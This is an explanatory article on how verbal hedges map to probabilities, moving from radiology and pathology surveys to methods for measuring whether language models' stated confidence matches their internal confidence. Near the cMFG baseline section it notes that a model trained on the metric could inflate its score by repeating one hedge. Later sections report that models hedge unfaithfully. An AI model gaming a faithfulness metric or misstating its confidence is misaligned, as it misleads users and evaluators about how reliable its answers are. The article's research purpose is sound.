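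Doctors disagree about how strong such words are. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys as evidence that expert ratings of hedges are unreliable. In the first, from 2000, 11 hospital doctors marked on a line the probability they attached to each of 18 expressions used in radiology reports. They repeated the task four more times, at least a week apart. For many common expressions, the doctors' answers differed both from each other's and from their own earlier ones. "Unlikely" and "probable" were among the most stable.

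The second survey asked 142 radiologists at one hospital which phrase they preferred for each of six levels of certainty.

| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completely confident | "consistent with" | 45% |
| Very high | "highly suggestive of" | 47% |
| High | "most likely" | 31% |
| Intermediate | "may represent" | 51% |
| Low | "unlikely" | 47% |
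| Very low | "very unlikely" | 40% |

Only one phrase received a majority, and that majority was slim. Agreement was 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Even radiologists who were equally sure of a diagnosis would often have described it differently.

Readers' interpretations of the reports add further variation. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee, in *Radiology Reports*, surveyed 33 radiologists and 67 other people. Most members of both groups chose the same percentage range in 26 of 36 questions, but the groups differed on terms including "probable" and "suggestive of".

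In *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, radiologists and referring physicians ranked terms by certainty. Individual rankings varied widely, but the average rank of "suggestive of" was similar in both groups, at 7.8 among radiologists and 7.6 among referring physicians. A single number for a hedge can therefore summarise a group's reading well and still be a poor guide to how one doctor understood one report.

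Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, keep this variation by representing each phrase as a distribution that weights every probability from 0 to 1. They fitted distributions to a survey of radiologists. In a simple illustration, they model "maybe" as a symmetrical curve that peaks at 0.5 and places about 69% of its weight between 0.25 and 0.75. If a model has an internal confidence of 0.6 and writes "maybe", a scorer that uses the single value 0.5 records a gap of 0.1, even though 0.6 is well within the word's normal range under the distribution.

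### Fixing the meanings by rule

Some hospitals have tried to remove the ambiguity by defining the words. Panicek and Hricak's *How sure are you, doctor?* describes a set of terms that they developed for radiologists in 2009 and included in every report so that readers could look up the meanings. Slides from the American College of Radiology list the percentages for these terms.

| Term | Defined probability |
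| --- | --- |
| "Consistent with" | above 90% |
| "Suspicious for" or "probable" | about 75% |
| "Possible" | about 50% |
| "Less likely" | about 25% |
| "Unlikely" | below 10% |

Some of these definitions differ from ordinary use, so a reader who didn't look them up could easily misjudge the terms. In the public survey that Liu and Cohan used to check their judge model, the median for "unlikely" was 20%, at least twice what the scale allows. The scale also sets "possible" at about 50%, whereas average estimates elsewhere range from 37% to 42%.

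Many doctors like the idea of a fixed scale. In *Communication in radiology*, 86% of referring physicians and roughly two thirds of radiologists were receptive to a standard set of terms. But approval does not show that readers apply the definitions. Petridis and colleagues cite a study in which people's interpretations of negative expressions matched official guidelines less closely than their interpretations of positive ones.

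A stricter approach ties each term to what the doctor can see. Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, compared this approach with radiologists' own wording in 983 reports on patients with suspected appendicitis. They sorted the reports by wording into negative, indeterminate and positive, then classified the same patients by rules that combined the width of the appendix with three signs of inflammation. One version of the rules counted an appendix as enlarged from 6 mm, the other from 7 mm. The table shows the share of patients in each group who had appendicitis.

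| Group | By the report's wording | By the 6 mm rules | By the 7 mm rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.8% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Indeterminate | 35.5% | not used | not used |
| Possible | not used | 12.5% | 19.4% |
| Probable | not used | 70.0% | 76.2% |
| Positive | 95.2% | 90.0% | 90.2% |

The rules gave "probable" a fairly precise meaning, close to the 75% that Panicek and Hricak had chosen. "Possible" came out far below their 50%. But the rules also gave fewer patients a clear answer. They put 46% in the uncertain groups with the 6 mm version and 28% with the 7 mm version, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists' wording.

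The radiologists also seem to have hedged more than they needed to. Two colleagues reread the 152 indeterminate reports without looking at the scans and tried to work out what the original radiologist had meant. They moved 33 to the negative group, including one that said "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded", and the published counts imply that only one of the 33 patients had appendicitis. Readers who knew the profession's habits could discount the hedge in a way that a program using a table of probabilities could not.

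### How often hedged diagnoses are right

Patient outcomes can show how often a disease is present when a report uses a particular hedge. The appendicitis study reports outcomes only for groups of words. It counts "likely" as positive, along with plain statements of appendicitis, and "probable" as indeterminate, so it does not give the share of patients who had appendicitis for either word alone.

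*Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* (Christopher and Ku, 2018) reports results for individual terms. Christopher and Ku collected 367 cases in which veterinary pathologists had examined lymph node cells from dogs and cats, then compared the diagnoses with later tissue samples.

| Term | Diagnoses | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Possible" | 15 | 86.7% |
| "Consistent with" | 14 | 85.7% |
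| "Compatible with" | 11 | 81.8% |
| "Probable" | 43 | 76.7% |
| "Suspicious" | 19 | 73.7% |
| "Cannot rule out" | 7 | 28.6% |

"Possible" diagnoses were right at least as often as "probable" ones, but the samples were small. A result of 13 correct diagnoses out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. Only "cannot rule out" differed significantly from the other terms. Christopher and Ku suggest replacing the many terms with a few risk categories based on actual outcomes.

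Whether a diagnosis was hedged at all was more informative, at least for cancer. All 94 unhedged cancer diagnoses in the analysis were right, compared with 48 of 66 hedged ones (73%). But when the pathologists said without hedging that there was no cancer, they were right in only 118 of 179 cases (66%). The study includes only animals that later had a tissue sample taken, so it probably overrepresents cases where a vet doubted a negative result.

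These figures measure factual calibration, so they cannot show what probability a pathologist had in mind when writing "possible". The pathologists may have been more cautious than they needed to be, or they may have used "possible" and "probable" interchangeably.

### Ranking hedges with language models

Rabaey and colleagues had language models compare hedges in pairs instead of asking doctors for a number for every phrase. Comparing two hedges is easier than choosing a percentage, and the researchers turned the resulting ranking into probabilities. They used 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which annotators had already marked 2,066 findings as tentative.

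They first used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the hedges attached to each finding and kept the 42 phrases that occurred at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).

Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and MedGemma, a medical model, then compared the phrases. In each comparison, a model read two sentences from real reports, with the finding replaced by a placeholder, and chose the one that expressed more certainty that the finding was present. Each model compared all 861 pairs of the 42 phrases ten times, making 34,440 comparisons across the four models.

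Rabaey and colleagues combined the results with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of competitive games. Every phrase starts with a score of 25 and a large margin of error. A phrase gains points when a model picks it and loses points when a model picks the other phrase, and a surprising result changes the scores more than an expected one. The margin shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Because the order of the comparisons affects the scores, the team ran the system ten times in different orders and averaged the results. "Most likely" scored highest, at 43.44, and "less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07.

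A formula converts a score m into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(m − m0)))

Here m0 is the score that corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a sets how quickly the probability rises with the score. Both values come from estimates by two radiologists, who read ten sentences containing each of the two extreme phrases and estimated how probable the finding was. Their estimates averaged 0.839 for "most likely" and 0.170 for "less likely".

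Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(m − m0). The left side is 1.65 for "most likely" and −1.59 for "less likely", a difference of 3.24. The scores differ by 36.37, so a is 3.24 / 36.37, or 0.089, and m0 is therefore 24.89.

For "most likely", the calculation then runs as follows:

1. The score is 43.44 − 24.89 = 18.55 points above the midpoint.
2. Multiplying by 0.089 gives 1.65.
3. exp(−1.65) is about 0.192.
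4. The probability is 1 / (1 + 0.192), or 0.839.

This returns the radiologists' estimate, as it should. A phrase with an invented score of 30 would get a probability of 0.61.

The team then gave each of the 2,066 tentative findings its own probability by comparing the sentence it appeared in with phrases in the ranking. Scoring each finding separately matters because the rest of the sentence can change the strength of a hedge. For example, "probably pneumonia given patient history" may convey a different certainty from "probably pneumonia" alone. The probabilities ranged from 0.10 to 0.89, with an average of 0.46.

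To test the ranking, six doctors each compared the same 50 pairs of phrases. They chose the same phrase as the ranking in 78% of cases on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and individual doctors ranged from 66% to 86%. Agreement among the doctors was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. That would mean two doctors chose the same phrase about 86% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with the ranking.

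The pairs were a random sample of the 861, so many probably combined a strong hedge with a weak one. Agreement on pairs close together in the ranking could be much lower. Some of the test material was also odd. The example sentences for "appear" included ones in which a structure appears "clear" or "well inflated", and it is hard to say what it would mean for the "finding" to be present in either.

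The probabilities are less reliable than the order of the phrases. Two radiologists estimated probabilities for two phrases, and the probabilities in between depend on the distances between TrueSkill scores. Those distances reflect how consistently the models ranked one phrase above another. If the models always ranked "very likely" above "likely", the two scores would move apart even if readers thought the phrases differed by only a few percentage points.

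The method also cannot show how many "likely" findings were present, because nobody compared the reports with later diagnoses. If radiologists were right about 95% of the findings they called "most likely", the formula would still give the phrase a probability of 0.839. This is acceptable for a test of faithful calibration, since stated confidence depends on how confident a sentence sounds. Using the number as a patient's risk of pneumonia would require outcome data like those in the appendicitis study.

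### Judge models as readers of hedges

Language models use many hedges that never appear in X-ray reports or probability surveys, such as "if I recall correctly". Evaluations usually have a judge model score how confident such sentences sound, and some use survey data to set the judge's scale. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the average values of 35 expressions from a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues.

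*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes a larger collection of human ratings for checking such judges. According to the paper, an earlier check covered only 18 expressions. To get more variety, the team asked GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high to completely uncertain. Five online workers then rated each sentence in a set of 10,000 from these answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

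The team then filtered the 50,000 ratings. They considered workers reliable if they gave 0 to any refusal to answer, as instructed. For each of the five levels, they calculated these workers' average rating and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from it. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. The final test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

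Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have been honest disagreements. If all the workers had rated sentences as the reliable ones did, a filter this wide would normally keep about two thirds of the ratings. The filter also favours sentences that sound as confident as the model was asked to sound. If a model was asked for moderate confidence but wrote a sentence that most people read as very doubtful, the filter would remove their ratings and probably the sentence too. The test set therefore contains fewer ambiguous hedges than real answers do.

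The paper compares several ways of predicting the average human rating. It reports squared errors, and the table gives their square roots, which are typical errors in points on the 100-point scale. The "decisiveness" prompt comes from earlier evaluations of faithful calibration.

| Method | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini with the decisiveness prompt | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt | 16.7 |
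| GPT-5 mini with a more direct prompt | 13.9 |
| GPT-5 with a more direct prompt | 13.5 |
| Small network trained on the intended levels | 9.2 |
| Small network trained on human ratings | 7.1 |

Changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's error more than replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 did, so two evaluations that use the same judge model can produce different scores if their prompts differ. The small network took 1.32 seconds to rate a set of answers that took GPT-5 more than ten minutes.

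The network's advantage is partly due to the design of the test. One version learned to predict the level of confidence the model was asked to express, and the filter had kept the ratings that fitted that level. The other version learned from ratings that had passed the same filter. About 61% of the test sentences come from the moderate level, so a program that gave every sentence the same middling score might do reasonably well, but the comparison doesn't include one. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model, and newer judges may be closer to human ratings.

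Errors of this size matter most for single answers. If a model has an internal confidence of 0.7 and writes a sentence that people read as 70% confident, a judge that rates the sentence 0.84 will make the answer look overconfident by 0.14. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but doesn't remove any consistent bias.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but they gave most of them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%. The models also treated "likely" and "unlikely" more nearly as opposites, with average values that added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

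A judge that reads hedges this way would overrate the confidence of a model that calls an effect "likely". If it also read "unlikely" as a higher probability than people do, it would underrate the confidence of a model that calls an effect "unlikely". In an evaluation with both kinds of answer, these opposite errors could partly cancel out in the average while making many individual scores less accurate.

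Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a number and asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase represents. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the first one, but a few did no better than chance. A model that fails this test would be a poor judge, however well it performs on other tasks.

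The content of a statement can also distort a judge's reading of the hedge. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment by Belem and others in which models assigned a higher probability to the same hedge when they treated the statement as true. The effect was much smaller in people. A judge might therefore rate "It is likely that Canberra is the capital of Australia" as more confident than "It is likely that Sydney is the capital of Australia", although the speaker sounds equally sure in both. Replacing the content with a placeholder, as Rabaey and colleagues did with the findings in X-ray reports, would remove the information that causes this error.

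## Measuring internal confidence and scoring the match

A hedge corpus records how much doubt a text expresses, but not how confident its author was. With language models, researchers can estimate the model's internal confidence in several ways.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) set out the comparison between stated and internal confidence that most later evaluations use. They define stated confidence as the probability a reader would give a claim based only on the answer's wording, which is close to what annotators judged when they graded "may" and "probably". They measure internal confidence by counting how often the model contradicts its own claim when it answers again.

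### Counting contradictions

The sampling method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a judge model extracts the claim without its hedge.
2. Researchers put the same question to the model K more times, with some randomness in its output.
3. The judge decides whether each new answer contradicts the claim.
4. Internal confidence is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it.

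Suppose a model writes, "This drug probably came onto the market in 1994." With K = 10, its further answers might look like this.

| Further answer | Times given | Contradicts 1994? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "1994" | 5 | no |
| "Probably 1994" | 1 | no |
| "In the mid-1990s" | 1 | no |
| "1996" | 2 | yes |
| "Possibly 1989" | 1 | yes |

Three of the ten answers contradict the claim, so the model's internal confidence is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If readers take "probably" to mean 0.7, the hedge matches the model's confidence.

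The method ignores hedges in the further answers, so "Probably 1994" counts the same as "1994". If all ten answers had been "possibly 1994, but I'm really not sure", the estimate would be 1, even though every answer expressed doubt.

Vague answers also count as agreement. If the model had answered "in the mid-1990s" all ten times, its confidence in 1994 would again be 1, although it may have had good grounds only for the decade. Yona and colleagues accepted this because models often give more detail in some answers than in others, and they did not want to treat that variation as doubt. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half.

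Liu and Cohan use a slightly different version, in which an answer that neither supports nor contradicts the claim counts as half a contradiction. A model that answered once and then gave 20 irrelevant replies would get a confidence of 0.5.

Most evaluations set K at 10 or 20, and Liu and Cohan cite earlier work that found little benefit beyond 20. Samples of this size are enough for averages over many questions, but estimates for single answers remain noisy. If 70% of a model's answers would agree with its claim in the long run, an estimate from 10 answers is off by about 0.11 on average, and one from 20 by about 0.08. Even a perfectly chosen hedge would therefore seem slightly wrong.

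The judge models add little error on short factual answers. Yona and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between confidence scores based on their judge and scores based on their own labels for 100 examples. In Liu and Cohan's check of 300 examples, the judge agreed with people 98% of the time.

A low rate of contradiction may not mean high confidence. A model might name London whenever it is asked for the birthplace of an obscure British novelist. All its answers would agree, so its estimated confidence would be 1, even though London is only its standard guess. Lowering the temperature also reduces contradictions, because it makes the answers less random, even though the model has learned nothing new.

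A model may also consistently repeat an error it learned in training. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has absorbed some of the conspiracy theories in its training data. It would be sure of a false claim, so stating the claim firmly would faithfully express its confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can fix them. Sampling alone cannot distinguish a learned error from a standard guess or real knowledge, because the answers agree in all three cases.

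### Other ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer, without any further sampling. But a hedge expresses confidence in a claim, which can be worded in many ways. If a model gives "1994" a probability of 0.5, "in 1994" 0.3 and "the year 1994" 0.15, its confidence in the year is 0.95, but no wording scores above 0.5. Long answers also score low whatever they claim, since even twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of only 0.36.

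Semantic entropy groups sampled answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording alone do not count as disagreement. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. For 7 answers that deny an effect and 3 that assert one, it is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61.

That number describes the model's uncertainty about the question, not its confidence in a particular claim. The entropy is 0.61 whether the model's original answer was the one it gave 7 times or the one it gave 3 times, although the hedge should express much less confidence in the second case. Entropy also has no fixed upper limit, so researchers have to convert it before they can compare it with a hedge. The usual grouping rule requires each answer to imply the other, which is stricter than requiring that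 they not contradict each other. It would put "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" in separate groups.

Another approach is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to "true". This measure, known as P(True), concerns the claim itself and needs only one extra query. However, it depends on how well the model judges answers, which is a different task from producing them. A weak model may favour one option regardless of the question.

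Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage is less suitable because the percentage is another statement by the model. Comparing it with a hedge shows only whether the two statements agree, and both could misrepresent the model's internal confidence in the same way.

Probes are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. They can detect information that never reaches the output, but they require access to the model's weights. A probe trained on labels that record which answers were correct estimates correctness, which differs from confidence when the model is sure of a wrong answer. Yona, Geva and Matias cite several studies in which probes for truth worked poorly on material unlike their training data.

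### When the estimates disagree

No independent record of a model's internal confidence exists to check these methods against, so researchers often test them by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random therefore scores 0.5. Yona, Geva and Matias cite an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, and a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for methods in general on realistic factual questions.

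AUROC is useful for measuring how well a method catches errors, but it is a poor test of how well the method estimates a model's internal confidence. Even a perfect estimate would score below 1 if the model had high internal confidence in some false answers, and another method could score higher by using outside information about which questions are hard.

Liu and colleagues, in *MetaFaith*, chose sampling partly because the other estimates they tried matched the models' hedges poorly. This reasoning is circular, since they wanted to measure how well hedges match confidence. The choice also had a large effect on the faithfulness score. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to one set of questions, the score was 0.59 with sampling and 0.13 with P(True). They also tested token probability, but the paper's formula is 1 minus the probability of the answer, which measures doubt instead of confidence. If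 they used it as written, the low scores for token probability mean little.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared three estimates of internal confidence on the same reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The first combines token probabilities with internal activity and carries doubt forward from earlier steps. If a step's own score and the preceding confidence were weighted equally, a step that scored 0.9 after a confidence of 0.5 would get 0.7.

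The second estimate uses only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The third adapts sampling to long texts. Gani and colleagues stop the trace just before a step, have the model continue it ten times, and count how many continuations are consistent with the original step. Because this takes a lot of computation, they test at most 20 steps in each trace.

The table gives the average confidence for two open models on two sets of hard questions.

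| Model | Questions | Internal activity | Token probabilities | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Graduate-level science | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | Graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Expert questions in many fields | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B | Expert questions in many fields | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Which model seems more confident depends on the estimation method. DeepSeek-R1-8B has higher estimated confidence on both sets with token probabilities, while QwQ-32B has higher estimated confidence with the other two methods. The method also changes which model seems more faithful. Averaged over five sets of questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B has the higher faithfulness score with internal activity (0.77 against 0.73) and token probabilities (0.78 against 0.76), but QwQ-32B is slightly ahead with sampling (0.67 against 0.66).

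Some of the disagreement comes from the scales. The estimate from token probabilities has no natural maximum, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. If they had divided by 10, a confidence of 0.90 would have been 0.72. This change would not affect the ranking of answers below the cap, but it would change every comparison with a hedge. Sampling is easier to interpret because 0.7 means that 70% of the model's further answers agreed with its claim. This makes it the best default for short factual answers, with a second method as a check.

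### The faithfulness score

With both numbers for each claim, Yona and colleagues score an answer with this formula:

F = 1 − the average of |stated confidence − internal confidence| over the claims in the answer

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so too much hedging affects the score as much as too little. An invented example of an answer is "Grapefruit juice affects this drug, possibly for more than a day."

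| Claim | Stated confidence | Internal confidence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The juice affects the drug. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The effect lasts more than a day. | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The average gap is 0.2, so F is 0.8. The model was slightly too firm about the effect and too cautious about how long it lasts, but F does not show the direction of either error. An evaluation should therefore also report the average signed gap, stated minus internal confidence. In this example it is (0.1 − 0.3) / 2 = −0.1, so the answer was too cautious overall.

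Averaging F over many answers can give a high score to a model that never hedges. Suppose such a model makes ten claims, nine with an internal confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.15. Its stated confidence is always 1, so F equals its internal confidence each time. The plain average is (9 × 0.95 + 0.15) / 10 = 0.87, even though the model didn't hedge the one claim it had little confidence in. Easier questions would raise its score further without any change in how it writes.

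Yona and colleagues therefore also use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which gives every level of confidence the same weight. They sort answers into ten equal bands of internal confidence, average F within each band and then average the bands. In the example, only two bands contain claims. They average 0.95 and 0.15, so the single doubtful claim counts as much as the nine confident ones together, and the score is (0.95 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.55.

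### What a constant hedge can score

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG, which they say a model scores if it always answers decisively or its decisiveness is random. Liu and Cohan describe 0.5 more broadly as the score when stated and internal confidence are completely unrelated, and Yona, Geva and Matias give a similar account.

The baseline for a model that never hedges follows from the definition. When all ten bands contain answers and confidence is spread evenly within them, F equals the model's internal confidence, which averages 0.5.

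But a model that hedges every claim equally, with a stated confidence of 0.5, scores much higher. Its gap is 0.5 for claims with an internal confidence of 0 or 1 and shrinks to 0 as internal confidence approaches 0.5. The average gap is 0.25, so the score is 0.75. Readers still can't tell from the hedge which claims are doubtful.

For any constant stated confidence d, the calculation has two parts:

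1. Claims with an internal confidence below d make up a share d of the range, and their average gap is d/2.
2. Claims above d make up a share 1 − d, and their average gap is (1 − d)/2.

The score is therefore 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2. A model that put "probably" in every answer, with d = 0.7, would score 1 − (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.71.

Random hedging scores 0.5 only if the model states either 0 or 1 at random. If its stated confidence is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third and the score is 0.67. Any strategy that ignores internal confidence will score between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on how often it uses middling hedges.

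A rank correlation helps separate these cases. Researchers rank the answers by internal confidence and again by stated confidence, then measure how closely the two orders agree. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table compares strategies when internal confidence is spread evenly.

| Strategy | cMFG | Rank correlation |
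| --- | --- | --- |
| Never hedge | 0.50 | none to calculate |
| Choose stated confidence at random from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | about 0 |
| Write "probably" (0.7) every time | 0.71 | none to calculate |
| Use a middling hedge (0.5) every time | 0.75 | none to calculate |
| State half the internal confidence | 0.75 | 1 |
| State the internal confidence exactly | 1.00 | 1 |

The two strategies that score 0.75 are not equally useful to a reader. A model that always states half its internal confidence is far too cautious, but its hedges put the claims in the right order, and a reader could learn to correct for them. If the hedge never changes, a reader can't recover the model's confidence in any particular claim. The correlation is not enough by itself either, because it is 1 for both the overcautious model and the perfect one.

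Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that faithfulness metrics do not penalise a model for repeating a hedge. A model trained to raise its cMFG could therefore improve its score a lot just by habitually using "probably".

### Empty bands and narrow ranges

The baselines above apply only when a model gives answers at every level of confidence, which is often not the case. On a yes-or-no question, a model usually gives the answer it favours, so its internal confidence in that answer is rarely below 0.5. If confidence is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and the evaluation skips the empty bands, a model that never hedges scores 0.75, and one that always states a confidence of 0.75 scores 0.875. A score of 0.75 could therefore represent progress on open questions but none on yes-or-no questions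 about drug interactions.

Counting an empty band as 0 is worse, because it lowers the score for confidence levels that the model never had. This seems to have affected some published scores. With all ten bands filled and one claim per answer, even the worst hedges would score about 0.25, since the gap can reach 1 only for claims with an internal confidence of 0 or 1. Yet *MetaFaith* reports a score of 0.00 for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini on a hallucination detection test. Scores this low suggest that some bands were empty, so they cannot be compared with the 0.5 baseline.

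Gani and colleagues use a variant called cMFG* that covers only the range of confidence in which the model's answers fall. They divide the answers into groups of equal size and weight each group by how much of the range it spans. Suppose half of a model's answers have an internal confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 and an average F of 0.7, while the other half have a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 and an average F of 0.9. The first group spans 0.3 and the second 0.1, so the score is (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.75.

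This makes the score more stable, but it raises the baseline for models whose confidence falls in a narrow range. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0, it scores 0.8 by never hedging and 0.9 by always stating a confidence of 0.8. So the cMFG* scores of 0.66 to 0.78 that Gani and colleagues report for the two models above are not evidence of better hedging than a cMFG of 0.6. It would be fairer to compare them with the best score that a single repeated hedge could get on the same answers.

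### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Yona and colleagues tested five models current in early 2024: three sizes of Google's Gemini, plus OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took questions from PopQA, which covers people and works that are often obscure, and Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. They removed as many ambiguous questions as they could, so that doubt would come from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from the question.

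The table shows the range of cMFG scores over the five models for three of the prompts.

| Prompt | PopQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the question | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with worked examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

Without an instruction to hedge, none of the models expressed any doubt, although even the best had an average internal confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. Their scores were close to 0.5, as expected for models that never hedge.

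The highest score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra on PopQA with the simple instruction. A model that always wrote "probably" would score slightly higher, 0.71, if its confidence were evenly spread. Adding worked examples lowered Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63, so neither prompt was reliably better.

The paper's plots of stated against internal confidence support Yona and colleagues' conclusion that the models hedged unfaithfully more strongly than the cMFG scores do. The plots cover two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and they show only a weak relationship between stated and internal confidence. Some answers were hedged despite high internal confidence, and others had no hedges despite low internal confidence.

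The instruction to hedge sometimes changed the answer as well. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*, one model named Harold Pinter under the plain prompt but said "probably" Alex van Warmerdam when told to hedge. Differences between prompts therefore reflect changes in the answers as well as in the hedging. The models also declined about 10% of questions with the simple instruction, compared with 1% without it, and the scores leave those questions out. If a model declines the questions it is least sure of, its score excludes the cases where hedging matters most.

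In May 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias wrote that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and took this as a sign of weak alignment between stated and internal confidence. The range is almost the same as in 2024. But a model could get any score in that range by repeating one well-chosen hedge in every answer, so the scores do not establish even a weak relationship between stated and internal confidence. They do not rule out a strong one either, since a model that is consistently far too cautious can score just as low.

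*MetaFaith* reports rank correlations alongside cMFG, and they are weak for most of its 16 models. However, it calculates them from average confidence on whole sets of questions. A model could get a high correlation by hedging more on hard sets than on easy ones, even if its hedges within each set were random. To find out whether a model hedges its doubtful answers, researchers need to calculate the correlation across individual answers within each set.

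## Where models' hedges fail to track their confidence

A model's hedges could be consistent even if people misread them. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is about 0.9. Most readers would think it far less sure than it is, but anyone who noticed the pattern could correct for it. Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges consistently and found that they mostly do not.

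### One hedge, many levels of confidence

Liu and Cohan had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, covering trivia, school science, logical inference and other tasks. They estimated the internal confidence behind each sentence by repeated sampling, then averaged it over all the sentences that contained a given hedge. If a model writes "likely" in four sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the average for "likely" is 0.7. They calculated these averages separately for each dataset, kept only hedges that appeared at least ten times, and treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

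The table gives some of the averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Hedge | Hard trivia | Obscure people and works | Spotting hallucinations | School science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model was more confident when it said "possibly" on school science than when it said "probably" on the other three tasks. People usually take "probably" to mean a probability of about 0.7, so the word understated the model's confidence by 0.26 on school science and overstated it by 0.12 on hard trivia.

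To measure this for every model, Liu and Cohan used the averages from one set of questions to predict the confidence behind the same hedges in new answers. When the new questions came from the same dataset, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models. When they came from a different dataset, the error rose for all 13 models, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

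The error within a dataset can be low even when the hedges are uninformative. If a model's internal confidence is close to 0.95 for nearly every science question, someone who guessed 0.95 each time without reading the hedges would also be nearly right. The hedges are informative only to the extent that predictions based on them are more accurate than that guess.

The instructions probably caused some of the shift between tasks. Liu and Cohan told the models to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging" and to provide only the hedged answer. A model that follows this literally has to hedge even when it is sure. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, although its internal confidence was 1. It could have written "I am certain", but the instructions encourage softer wording. For eight of the models, the average confidence behind a hedge correlated with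 accuracy on the dataset at 0.6 or higher, which is consistent with the models using the same few hedges on easy and hard questions.

Biomedical cue words such as "or" are also used differently in clinical reports and research abstracts. Such a word may not be a hedge at all, but the rest of the sentence usually shows whether it is. A model's "possibly" is always a hedge, but the confidence behind it varies from task to task, and readers can't tell this from the sentence. They could allow for the difficulty of the question, but people often ask a model because they can't judge that difficulty themselves. A researcher who converts a model's hedges into numbers therefore has to refit the conversion for each task.

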